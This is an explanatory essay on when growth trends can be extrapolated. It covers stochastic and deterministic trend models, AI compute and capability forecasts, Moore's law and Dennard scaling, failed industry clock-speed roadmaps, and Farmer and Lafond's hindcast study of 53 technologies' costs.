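# When Trends in Computing and AI Capability Can Be Extrapolated

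## Extrapolating a trend and what it assumes

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures how fast a quantity has grown and assumes that it will keep growing at that pace. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. AI forecasters extrapolate training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), models' scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks), and the length of the tasks that models can complete.

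Reduced-form extrapolation projects a quantity from its own past values, without modeling what makes it grow. A structural model forecasts the quantity from the causes of its growth, such as investment, research effort and computing power. Economists have long disagreed about whether a forecast can leave out these causes, and the same dispute is now current in AI. Part of the disagreement is about what it means to call a trend stable.

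### Growth on a logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at A and multiplies by g each year, it reaches A × gᵗ after t years. The logarithm of that is log A + t × log g, which rises by log g every year. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A steeper line means faster growth. If the line bends downward, the growth rate has fallen, even though the quantity may still increase by more each year than it did the year before.

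The doubling time is the time a quantity growing at a constant rate takes to double. With a doubling time of m months, the quantity doubles 12/m times a year, so it multiplies by 2 to the power of 12/m each year. A doubling time of twenty-four months gives a yearly factor of 1.41, twelve months gives 2, seven months gives 3.3 and four months gives 8. Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth over several years. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold in five years, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold. A yearly factor can also be converted into a doubling time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, puts the growth of training compute for leading models at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010,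 which corresponds to a doubling time of about six to four and a half months.

Real series fluctuate around any trend line. The drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the quantity, and the volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around the drift. A structural break is a lasting change in either. Statisticians call a series stationary when its average and variability stay the same over time. The level of a growing quantity can never be stationary, because its average keeps rising, but its growth rate can be.

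### Three meanings of a stable trend

Suppose a quantity is 1 in year 0 and 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 45 and 64 in the following years. It doubled every year for five years, then grew by a factor of only 1.41 a year for two years. At its old pace it would have reached 128 by year 7. Forecasters who agree on these numbers, and agree that the trend before the slowdown was one doubling a year, can still disagree widely about year 11.

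A forecaster who assumes that the quantity returns to a fixed trend line after a shock will treat the two slow years as a dip and forecast 2,048, the value on the old line. The quantity then has to grow faster than usual for a while to get there.

Another possible assumption is that the growth rate is constant but shocks to the level are permanent. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Under it, growth resumes from 64 at one doubling a year and reaches 1,024, half the fixed-line figure, because the quantity never makes up the lost year.

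Alternatively, the growth rate itself may have changed, and the slower growth may continue. If the quantity now doubles every two years, it reaches only 256.

| Assumption | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level returns to a fixed line | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| The growth rate is constant; shocks to the level last | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| The growth rate has changed | 91 | 128 | 181 | 256 |

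The growth rate is stationary under both the fixed line and lasting shocks, so a forecaster cannot choose between them by showing that growth has been steady. The example also makes forecasting easier by supplying the drift. A forecaster who had to estimate it under lasting shocks would average all seven yearly changes, get six-sevenths of a doubling a year, and forecast about 690.

The choice matters even more for the size of the forecast error. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a set of university teaching notes, derives this error for the fixed line and the random walk. Call the lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks) h, and the standard deviation of a single year's shock σ. If the level returns to a fixed line, the forecast misses only by the target year's shock, so the typical error is σ at any lead time. If shocks last, the forecast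 misses by the sum of h shocks, so the typical error is σ times the square root of h. With the σ of 2 used for the notes' simulated data, the 95% range at 25 steps ahead is plus or minus 3.9 around a fixed line and plus or minus 19.6 for a random walk. According to the notes, most economists find the narrow range too optimistic in practice. Both results assume that the drift is known, and estimating it from a short record widens the range further.

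A forecaster who looks only at the central line can miss all this. The forecasting textbook section *Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits both models to yearly visitor numbers for Australia. Both give the same growth, 0.17 million people a year, but the forecast ranges are much wider for the stochastic model, in which shocks last. The section adds that the deterministic model, a fixed line, implicitly assumes that its slope will never change.

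Economists spent a decade trying to settle from data which meaning is right for gross national product, a measure of a country's total output. Many of them followed Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, in concluding that shocks to output last. Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, asked whether anyone could know that from the American record since the Second World War, and whether it mattered. Their abstract reads, in full, "No, and maybe not." The fixed line and the random walk differ only in whether a surprise today should change the forecast for the indefinite future, and no finite record extends that far. Christiano and Eichenbaum found that a small change in the statistical model they fitted to the same data reversed the answer, and they thought "we don't know" was the right reply even for a horizon as short as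 five years. Rudebusch (1992), in a re-examination also titled *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, likewise found that the standard tests could not separate the two models for many series, although the models describe the persistence of shocks very differently.

Those economists had about four decades of quarterly figures for a well-measured quantity, while some AI series go back only to 2019. A forecaster cannot tell from such a short series whether a slow year is a dip, a permanent loss or a new growth rate. The forecaster can, however, run a hindcast, which means making the forecast as if from a past date, with only the data available then, and comparing it with what followed. A hindcast needs a resolution, a measurement agreed beforehand that decides whether the forecast came true. Benchmarks often fail to provide one because they reach saturation, meaning the best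 models score so high that their scores no longer separate them.

### Lucas's objection

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to distrust even a regularity that has passed every such test. People's decisions depend on the conditions they face, so a pattern in those decisions can break when the conditions change. Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explained this with American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards, and on the fourth it often punts, or kicks the ball away. In Sargent's invented season, the Houston Oilers punt on fourth down in their own territory 100% of the time in one game, 93% in the next, and 100% in the two after that. Anyone can predict from this record that Houston will punt in the same situation next week, even against a team it has never met, without understanding football.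 If the league's commissioner then gives teams six downs, the fourth is no longer the last chance, and the record is useless for predicting what Houston will do on it.

Sargent accepted that econometric models, which are systems of equations fitted to past behaviour, seemed to have forecast well as long as governments kept to their usual policies. They failed when policy moved outside its past range. For example, standard models built in the late 1960s did not predict how the unprecedented deficits and money creation of the 1970s would affect output, employment and prices.

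AI trends face the same problem because they also result from decisions. Training compute has grown because companies kept buying more chips, and they could buy fewer if revenue disappointed or chips ran short. Benchmark scores depend on what developers decide to train for. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which is closely related to Lucas's point: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, because developers can raise the score without improving the underlying ability as much.

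The objection is more useful for deciding what to watch than for predicting when a trend will end. Until the commissioner spoke, the person who extrapolated was right every week, and someone who warned each Saturday that the rules might change would have gained nothing.

### Forecasting without knowing the cause

Economists responded to Lucas by building structural models of people's preferences, beliefs and constraints, which they hoped would still hold after a change of policy. The essay *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled* argues that such models need strong assumptions that are often wrong, and that they are much simpler than the world because people have to be able to understand them.

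AI forecasters use both approaches. Sarma and colleagues name two organisations as the main practitioners of trend extrapolation. Epoch AI keeps data on training compute and combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR tests AI models and measures their time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson built structural models. Cotra's 2020 model estimated when developers would have computing power comparable to biological benchmarks, mainly the human brain. Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback that arises when AI systems speed up AI research.

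Sarma and colleagues find serious weaknesses in both extrapolation and structural models. Extrapolation rests on observable data, but it assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Structural models have explicit assumptions, but estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them move the forecast by decades. Cotra's median date was around 2050, while later analysts who put newer trend data into similar models got central estimates around 2030. That shift shows that structural models can also rely heavily on extrapolation. They include a theory of how computing power leads to capability, but much of their estimate of future computing power comes from a trend line.

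Scott Alexander (2026) makes the best case for extrapolating without a full theory in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts the remark that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out, but denies that this tells anyone when it will flatten. AI progress has some causes that forecasters can model, such as the cost of building data centres, and others that nobody understands well, such as why larger models keep getting better or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. A trend line reflects the combined effect of all of them. In Alexander's example, the airspeed record kept climbing even though each technology flattened, because jets took over when propellers reached their limit. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody would pay for the next technology, and he grants that an engineer and an economist together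 could have predicted this.

Where such knowledge is missing, Alexander defaults to Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life, a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t + r) chance of lasting another r years. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives t = 7, so the chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22%, which is Alexander's figure. The trend has a 50% chance of lasting seven more years and only a one in three chance of lasting until 2040, so Lindy's law supports long-range forecasts much less than people who quote it may suppose.

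Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts that a trend will stop, citing forecasters who predicted a flattening too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasters kept predicting the same for solar installations. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted flattening curves to METR's time horizons, and by his account the next model released proved them wrong. These examples are good warnings, but he chose them because the forecasts failed. They cannot show which side should bear the burden of proof without a count of how often people have correctly predicted a flattening.

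Critics such as the physicist David Deutsch reject the default itself. Deutsch holds that a statistical trend offered without an account of its cause explains nothing, and so gives no reason to expect more of the same. The annualised revenue of Anthropic, an AI company, rose about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times current world output. But world output has its own steady trend of a few percent growth a year, and the two trends cannot both continue. Telling which one will give way requires information beyond the charts. Lindy's law has a further weakness here. Its calculation assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life, but people tend to start charting a quantity when its growth has become spectacular.

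In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), a former Epoch AI researcher, writes that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the pace of progress on tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. For tasks that AI cannot do at all, he prefers to reason from their intrinsic difficulty, since there is no trend to extend. He cites economists who assumed that future AI would be like the AI of their day. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well where a programmer could specify the procedure, but deep learning, in which a system learns from examples, proved them wrong within a decade. These economists misjudged which tasks AI would come to do, however, and their mistakes are weak evidence about whether a measured growth rate would hold.

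Erdil's own alternative is to reason from causes. He supposes that the computing effort needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's lies somewhere between what developers have spent so far, perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper bound on what evolution could have used. He treats every order of magnitude in between as equally likely. A thousandfold rise in cumulative effort by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen or more orders of magnitude, which gives about a 20% chance of discovering such algorithms by then. He halves this to allow for doubts about the model, then argues that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power. The estimate doesn't rely on a trend in AI capability, but it does assume a growth rate for computing effort and an even spread of probability over a range that nobody has explored.

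## Computer chips: transistor counts, clock speeds and energy use

AI forecasts based on computing power depend on chips improving, and chips have a much longer record than AI does. Since the 1960s engineers have tracked the number of transistors, the tiny switches that process data, on a chip. They have also tracked clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second) and the energy each computation uses. All three improved steadily for about thirty years, and people called any of them "Moore's law". Energy efficiency began to improve more slowly after 2000, and clock speed stopped rising around 2005, while transistor counts kept doubling.

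### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, explained how the cost per component of an integrated circuit depends on the number of components. An integrated circuit puts many components, such as transistors and resistors, on one piece of silicon. Adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper because they share the silicon and the package. Past a certain number, the cost per component rises again because a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. The number that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, so he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

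According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore based his forecast on a line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. The forecast still did well. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings over the decade instead of the ten he predicted, so his forecast was too high by a factor of two after ten years.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth in components per chip into three causes. The number had grown about 65,000-fold from a single transistor in 1959. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as using space that earlier designs had wasted on wiring and insulation. Chip area had therefore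 contributed 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6.

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and their lines to keep getting narrower, since he saw no fundamental obstacle to either for years. But the newest memory chips had hardly any wasted space left, so he expected clever design to increase the number of components per chip by only another factor of four. Without clever design, that number would have doubled 9.3 times in the previous sixteen years, or once every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the pace might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

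Moore therefore arrived at the two-year version of his law, the one people still quote, by identifying a source of growth that was about to run out and forecasting a break in the trend, not by extending the earlier trend. He also changed his measure. The 1965 article used the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component, while the 1975 talk used the number on the most complex chips for sale.

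His forecast of several million components within ten years was about right for memory chips and far too high for processors. By 1985 manufacturers could put a million bits on a memory chip, each with a transistor and a capacitor, while Intel's 386 processor had 275,000 transistors. His predicted growth rate proved more accurate than his predicted count. *CPU DB*, a database of processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, lists 2,300 transistors for Intel's 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor, in 1971. *Looking to the Future*, a trade-press article on the industry's roadmaps, gives 15 billion for a leading chip of 2016, Nvidia's P100. That is 22.6 doublings in 45 years, or one every two years. The P100 is a much larger graphics chip, so the comparison somewhat overstates the trend, and a 45-year average can hide periods of faster and slower growth.

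### Why shrinking transistors once made chips faster

Doubling the number of transistors on a chip would have been of limited use if it had also doubled the power drawn, because the chip would have overheated. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster at the same power per unit area. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out how to do this, and engineers now call the result Dennard scaling.

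Suppose each new generation of chips cuts every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size, and designers cut the voltage by the same factor. The transistor's area falls to 0.49, so twice as many fit on the same silicon. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, falls to 0.7. The energy needed to switch it is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so that energy falls to 0.7 × 0.49, or 0.34. The transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, which allows a clock 1.4 times as fast. Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so each transistor draws 0.49 of its former power. With twice as many transistors each drawing half the power, the heat per unit area is unchanged.

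If the voltage stays where it is, the benefit disappears:

| Per generation | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit area | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

In practice, voltage kept falling slowly for a while. According to *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, a teaching page from Gustavus Adolphus College, each generation used to allow 2.8 times as many switches per unit of energy as the one before, enough to run twice as many transistors 1.4 times as fast on the same power. Later generations allowed only twice as many switches, enough to run the extra transistors but not to raise the clock speed.

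Voltage stopped falling because a transistor never switches off completely. It turns on when the voltage at its gate, the terminal that controls it, passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through. To lower the supply voltage without making the transistor slow, designers have to lower the threshold too, and each cut of about a tenth of a volt increases the leakage roughly tenfold. Shrinking the transistor does not change this relationship, which depends on temperature.

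Dennard and colleagues warned in 1974 that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired", according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on an online forum. The problem did not limit chips for thirty years because designers had started from a high voltage. Keast (2006), in slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, calculates that lowering the supply from 5 volts to 1 volt cut power 25-fold by itself. Dennard wrote in a 2006 report for IBM that leakage had become a significant part of a fast chip's power by the 90-nanometre generation of the early 2000s, which had supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts.

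The insulating layer under the gate had also become too thin. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives a minimum thickness of about seven atoms, below which current leaks through the layer. In 2007 manufacturers introduced a hafnium-based insulator that eased this problem but did not address the threshold voltage.

### Clock speeds and the forecasts for them

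The 4004 ran at up to 740 kilohertz, or 740,000 steps a second. By the mid-2000s the fastest processors ran at near 4 gigahertz, more than 5,000 times as fast, an average of one doubling every 2.7 years for 34 years. In 2004 Intel cancelled two planned processors that would have run too hot. In slides from 2006, Keast described processor speed as having stalled for the first time in 35 years, and clock speeds have since stayed at roughly 4 to 6 gigahertz. In 2005, when the trend was 34 years old, Lindy's law would have given it an 87% chance of lasting another five years.

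Engineers were still extrapolating the growth in clock speeds shortly before it stalled. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a textbook chapter written when the fastest chips ran at slightly above 3 gigahertz, predicts 10 gigahertz within five years. It reports that clock speeds were doubling every three years, which would give 9.5 gigahertz in that time.

The industry's joint forecasts went much further. Chipmakers and their suppliers wrote and regularly revised a fifteen-year plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The clock speeds below, in gigahertz, come from its 2001 and 2005 editions.

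| Forecast for | 2001 edition | 2005 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 |
| 2020 | – | 73.1 |

Even if we generously put actual clock speeds at 6 gigahertz, the 2001 edition's forecasts were too high by a factor of almost two for 2010 and nearly five for 2016. The 2005 edition's forecasts were too high by a factor of more than six for 2016 and twelve for 2020. If we use 4 gigahertz instead, each factor is 1.5 times as large. The 2005 edition was more optimistic than the 2001 edition, even though clock speeds had already begun to stall.

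*The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (Kahng, 2013) describes how the committee set these figures by examining why clock speeds had grown, rather than simply extending the trend. Kahng co-chaired the group responsible for chip design. Until 2001, clock speeds had risen faster than transistor speeds because designers kept dividing the work into smaller steps, so that a signal passed through fewer transistors in each clock cycle. By 2001 they could hardly make the steps any shorter. The group therefore projected that clock speeds would rise only as fast as transistor speeds, at 17% a year. Moore had successfully used the same kind of reasoning in 1975, but this time the group had not accounted for heat.

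The problem could have been found from the 2005 edition's own numbers. A chip's power is roughly proportional to its transistor count times capacitance times voltage squared times clock speed. The edition projected that, from 2005 to 2013, the number of transistors on a high-performance processor would rise eightfold, the width of its wiring would fall to 0.36 of its 2005 value, its voltage would fall only from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, and its clock speed would rise 4.4-fold. If capacitance shrinks in line with the wiring, these changes would raise power about 8.4-fold, yet the edition allowed an increase of only 19%, from 167 to 198 watts. This check is crude because designers can leave much of a chip idle, but they would have had to cut its activity about sevenfold to stay within that limit.

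Other engineers had made more accurate predictions by modelling the causes in more detail. Around 2000, computer architects simulated how wires slow down as chips shrink, and found no way of scaling existing designs to improve performance by more than 12.5% a year. Processors had been improving by 50% to 60% a year for a decade.

In 2007 the ITRS accepted a limit of 130 watts per chip and cut its projected growth in clock speed to 8% a year. By 2013 the likely figure was 4%. Kahng writes that product frequencies were already visibly flattening when the group chose 8%. It avoided zero because it feared that this would "stall device and circuit innovation needed by other semiconductor products". The 8% figure was therefore partly meant to encourage innovation and was not the committee's best estimate.

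Some readers treated the ITRS forecasts as data. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart from the website of Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses historical prices and specifications up to 1999 and ITRS forecasts from 2001 to 2016. Because the later points are forecasts, the chart cannot show whether the trend continued after 1999.

An industry roadmap that Rusu (2001) showed in a talk for Intel erred in the other direction, putting the "across-chip" clock at only 2.66 gigahertz in 2008. It defined clock speed differently from the ITRS figures, which describe small local circuits that can run faster than signals crossing the whole chip. Whether the industry's clock speed forecasts look too high or too low therefore depends on which of the two one uses.

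### Energy per computation

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported in 2010 that computations per joule of energy had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s. The trend covered vacuum tubes as well as chips, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained more than 98% of the variation. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger reexamined the data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000.

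The slowdown was about ten years old when the 2010 paper appeared. A good fit could not rule it out, because a few missing doublings at the end hardly affect the fit of a series that has doubled nearly forty times. They do greatly affect a forecast. Extrapolating from 2000 to 2015 at the old pace would have predicted a rise in efficiency of about 750-fold. At the later pace, efficiency rose about 55-fold, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of 14.

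Most of the change follows from the end of Dennard scaling, which reduced the improvement per generation from 2.8 times (1.5 doublings) to two times (one doubling). If generations had kept arriving at the same intervals, that alone would have lengthened the doubling time from 1.57 years to about 2.3. The physical limit on the energy needed to erase a bit did not cause the slowdown, since even the best supercomputers of 2022 were decades away from it at the slower pace.

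The rate of improvement in energy efficiency also depends on how efficiency is defined. Koomey's series describes computers running at full output. The chipmaker AMD measured laptop processors in typical use, when they are idle most of the time, and reported a 31.7-fold improvement from 2014 to 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. Its target was 25-fold.

### What kept transistor counts growing

A new generation of chips needs new machines to print the circuits, new materials, new testing equipment and new design software, all at about the same time. A supplier that needs years to develop a machine has to know what its customers will want when the machine is ready. The purpose of the ITRS was to synchronise the industries that supply these products, and according to Kahng, well over a thousand scientists and engineers worked on it.

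The roadmap also encouraged competition. According to the 2001 edition, companies often used its figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule. Under the 1994 edition, dimensions were to shrink to 0.7 times their previous size every three years, but the industry did it every two.

Keeping up this steady pace required ever more money and researchers. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory also grows exponentially, with a doubling time usually given as four years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means that progress per researcher halved about every ten years. The number of researchers was calculated from companies' research spending and the wages of skilled workers, so the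 estimate depends on which companies are included, but even a much smaller increase would mean that progress per researcher fell. If companies had kept research effort at its 1970s level, the growth in density would have slowed decades ago.

The abstract for the 2006 reprint of Moore's article calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, as many people have. If companies kept to the trend because they had made it their target, the record is weaker evidence of an underlying law of technology. It may still be good evidence for a forecaster, who only needs the growth to continue. When a company falls behind schedule and spends more to catch up, it pushes the level back towards a fixed trend line, and forecast errors are narrowest in that case. The ITRS did not quite keep to a fixed line, because when companies got ahead in the late 1990s, it moved its target dates earlier to match them, which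 made their lead permanent.

Clock speed can be used to test how much setting a target affects progress by itself. The same organisation published targets for clock speed and transistor counts in the same documents, for the same companies. For 2016, the 2005 edition forecast 8.8 billion transistors for a high-performance processor in volume production and 17.7 billion for a newly introduced one. Nvidia's P100 had 15 billion, between the two forecasts. The clock-speed target for that year was 39.7 gigahertz, and no company came near it.

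A second failure concerned the size of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. The 2005 edition projected that the industry would move from 300-millimetre to 450-millimetre wafers in 2012, but *Looking to the Future* found it still using 300-millimetre wafers in 2016. A shared target can keep a trend steady as long as the goal is physically possible and companies expect to earn back the rising cost. The target could not reduce transistor leakage, and manufacturers did not pay for larger wafers despite it. Someone who extrapolates a coordinated trend therefore has to monitor whether the participants can still afford it.

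The committee overestimated the trend that had just ended, but it also set some targets too low. In both the 2001 and 2005 editions, it expected transistors per processor to double only every three years, because it thought that dimensions would shrink more slowly. Extending the old two-year pace would have been closer to what happened.

### Computing over a century

Moore's law covers only part of the history of computing. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, William Nordhaus (2007) compared machines by how much calculation they performed, starting with people working by hand. He estimated that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Progress became much faster around the Second World War.

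In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined long-term data on information processing, storage and transmission. They concluded that progress had been faster than exponential, with the growth rate rising over time. Such a curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so extrapolating from an early growth rate would have underestimated later progress.

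Nordhaus's single break is hard to distinguish from a gradual acceleration in such a record, because a few pre-war machines represent decades of progress. A forecaster who assumes a single break would extrapolate the new rate, while one who assumes gradual acceleration would expect the rate to keep rising. Improvement in energy efficiency, by contrast, slowed after 2000. Growth in computing has been steady for a few decades at a time, but the long record gives no reason to treat any one stretch's rate as permanent.

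### Which Moore's law

The popular claim that computers double in performance every 18 months comes from David House, an Intel executive. In 1975 he combined Moore's two-year doubling of transistor counts with the higher speed of smaller transistors, so his version depended on Dennard scaling, while Moore's did not. In 2000 both trends were called Moore's law and had decades of data behind them, but Dennard scaling was about to end, removing one cause of the performance growth in House's version.

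| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per product | 2.0 years (1971–2016) | 2.1 years (2016–2024) |
| Transistors per piece of silicon | 2.0 years (1971–2016) | 2.9 years (2016–2024) |
| Computations per joule | 1.57 years (from the 1950s) | 2.6 years (after 2000) |
| Clock speed | 2.7 years (1971–2005) | Almost no growth |

Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon that work as one chip. Nvidia could not have used a single piece with the same total area, because the machines that print circuits expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, a limit that the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) already listed in 2005. Joining pieces keeps the number of transistors per product growing at close to the pace of Moore's law, but it does not make each transistor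 smaller or cheaper.

Growth in transistor density has slowed more clearly. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation at the end of 2025. It advertises about 15% higher density than the previous generation, whereas a new generation once doubled density. With a gain of that size, the cost per transistor falls only if the cost of a finished wafer rises by less than about 15%. TSMC does not publish its prices, but trade estimates put the increase well above 15%.

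This is a larger departure from the past than the transistor counts suggest, because cost was the steadiest part of the old trend. Before 1999 the industry put four times as many transistors on a chip every three years, at 1.4 times the price per chip. The ITRS then switched its plan to twice as many every two years at a constant price. Transistor growth slowed from a doubling every 18 months to one every two years, but the cost of a transistor fell 29% a year under both plans.

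Buyers of computing care more about performance than about transistor counts, clock speeds or energy use. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results on a standard set of programs for systems sold between 2017 and 2024. Performance kept rising without faster clocks, but the fitted line rises by a constant amount of about 1.1 points a year. The percentage gain therefore shrinks each year, so ordinary processors are no longer improving exponentially on this measure. AI chips have done better, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that their performance per dollar doubles roughly every two to two and a half years.

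A forecaster who extended all three trends by fifteen years in 2000 would have been right about transistor counts, too high by a factor of 14 on energy efficiency, and wrong about clock speed within about five years. All three trends had been steady for decades, so the forecaster could not have known from past growth alone which to trust. The forecaster could have worked this out from the relation between voltage and leakage, which engineers had known about since 1974.

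## Fifty-three technologies: a test of extrapolation on past data

To learn how often steady trends last, and how wide a range to put around a forecast, we need to make the same kind of forecast for many technologies and measure the errors. A few trends in computer chips are not enough. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the inflation-adjusted unit cost of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene. They ran 6,391 hindcasts, each using six years of data up to a past date to predict later costs that were already known. They also derived a formula for the expected size of the errors, which forecasters can use to calculate the range in advance.

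### The error formula

Farmer and Lafond assumed that the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift, and they wrote K for its volatility. They used natural logarithms, so a small drift is close to the yearly percentage change in cost. A drift of −0.10 means that cost falls by about 10% a year. The approximation is less accurate for larger drifts, and a drift of −0.50 means that cost falls by 39% a year.

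The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extends the latest cost at that rate. The values in between cancel in this average, so the estimate is the last value minus the first, divided by m. An unusual first or last value can therefore distort the forecast, while a temporary deviation in between has no effect.

Suppose the forecast looks t years ahead. The forecast is the latest value plus t times the estimated drift. The outcome is the latest value plus t times the true drift, plus the t shocks that arrive in the meantime. The error is the difference between them:

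error = t × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next t shocks

If the shocks are independent, each adds K² to the variance, so together they contribute t × K². The estimated drift is an average over m past shocks, which gives it a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies that estimate by t, and multiplying a quantity by t multiplies its variance by t², so misestimating the drift contributes K² × t²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two contributions add up:

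variance of the error = K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term alone gives the square-root rule for a random walk with known drift. The second term grows faster because a small error in the estimated drift moves the forecast further from the truth every year. The two terms are equal when t equals m, meaning the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. At that horizon, the expected error from misjudging the drift is as large as the expected error from random changes during the forecast period.

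The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, and a short record can understate it by chance. When errors are measured in units of the estimated volatility, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The increase is 6% with 37 yearly changes, but with five the expected squared error doubles. Errors measured this way follow Student's t-distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution.

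Most cost records are too short to test the formula on one technology at a time. But dividing each forecast error by the estimated volatility and by the square root of t + t²/m should give the same distribution for every technology and lead time. Farmer and Lafond could therefore pool the error of a two-year forecast for milk with that of a fifteen-year forecast for memory chips.

### The hindcasts

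Most of the data came from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and others assembled at the Santa Fe Institute. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series, each covering between 8 and 79 years, and kept the 53 in which cost had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They used the first six years of each series, which give five yearly changes, to forecast cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead. Then they moved the six-year window forward a year and repeated this until the data ran out. Five changes are a poor basis for a forecast, but using so few left more outcomes to test against.

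The 6,391 hindcasts overlap, so one bad year affects many of them and they are not independent tests. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial data sets with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities, ran the same procedure on them, and recorded how much the errors varied by chance. Long series also carry more weight than short ones because they produce more hindcasts. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 hindcasts, about a fifth of the total, and the six longest series account for more than half. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively.

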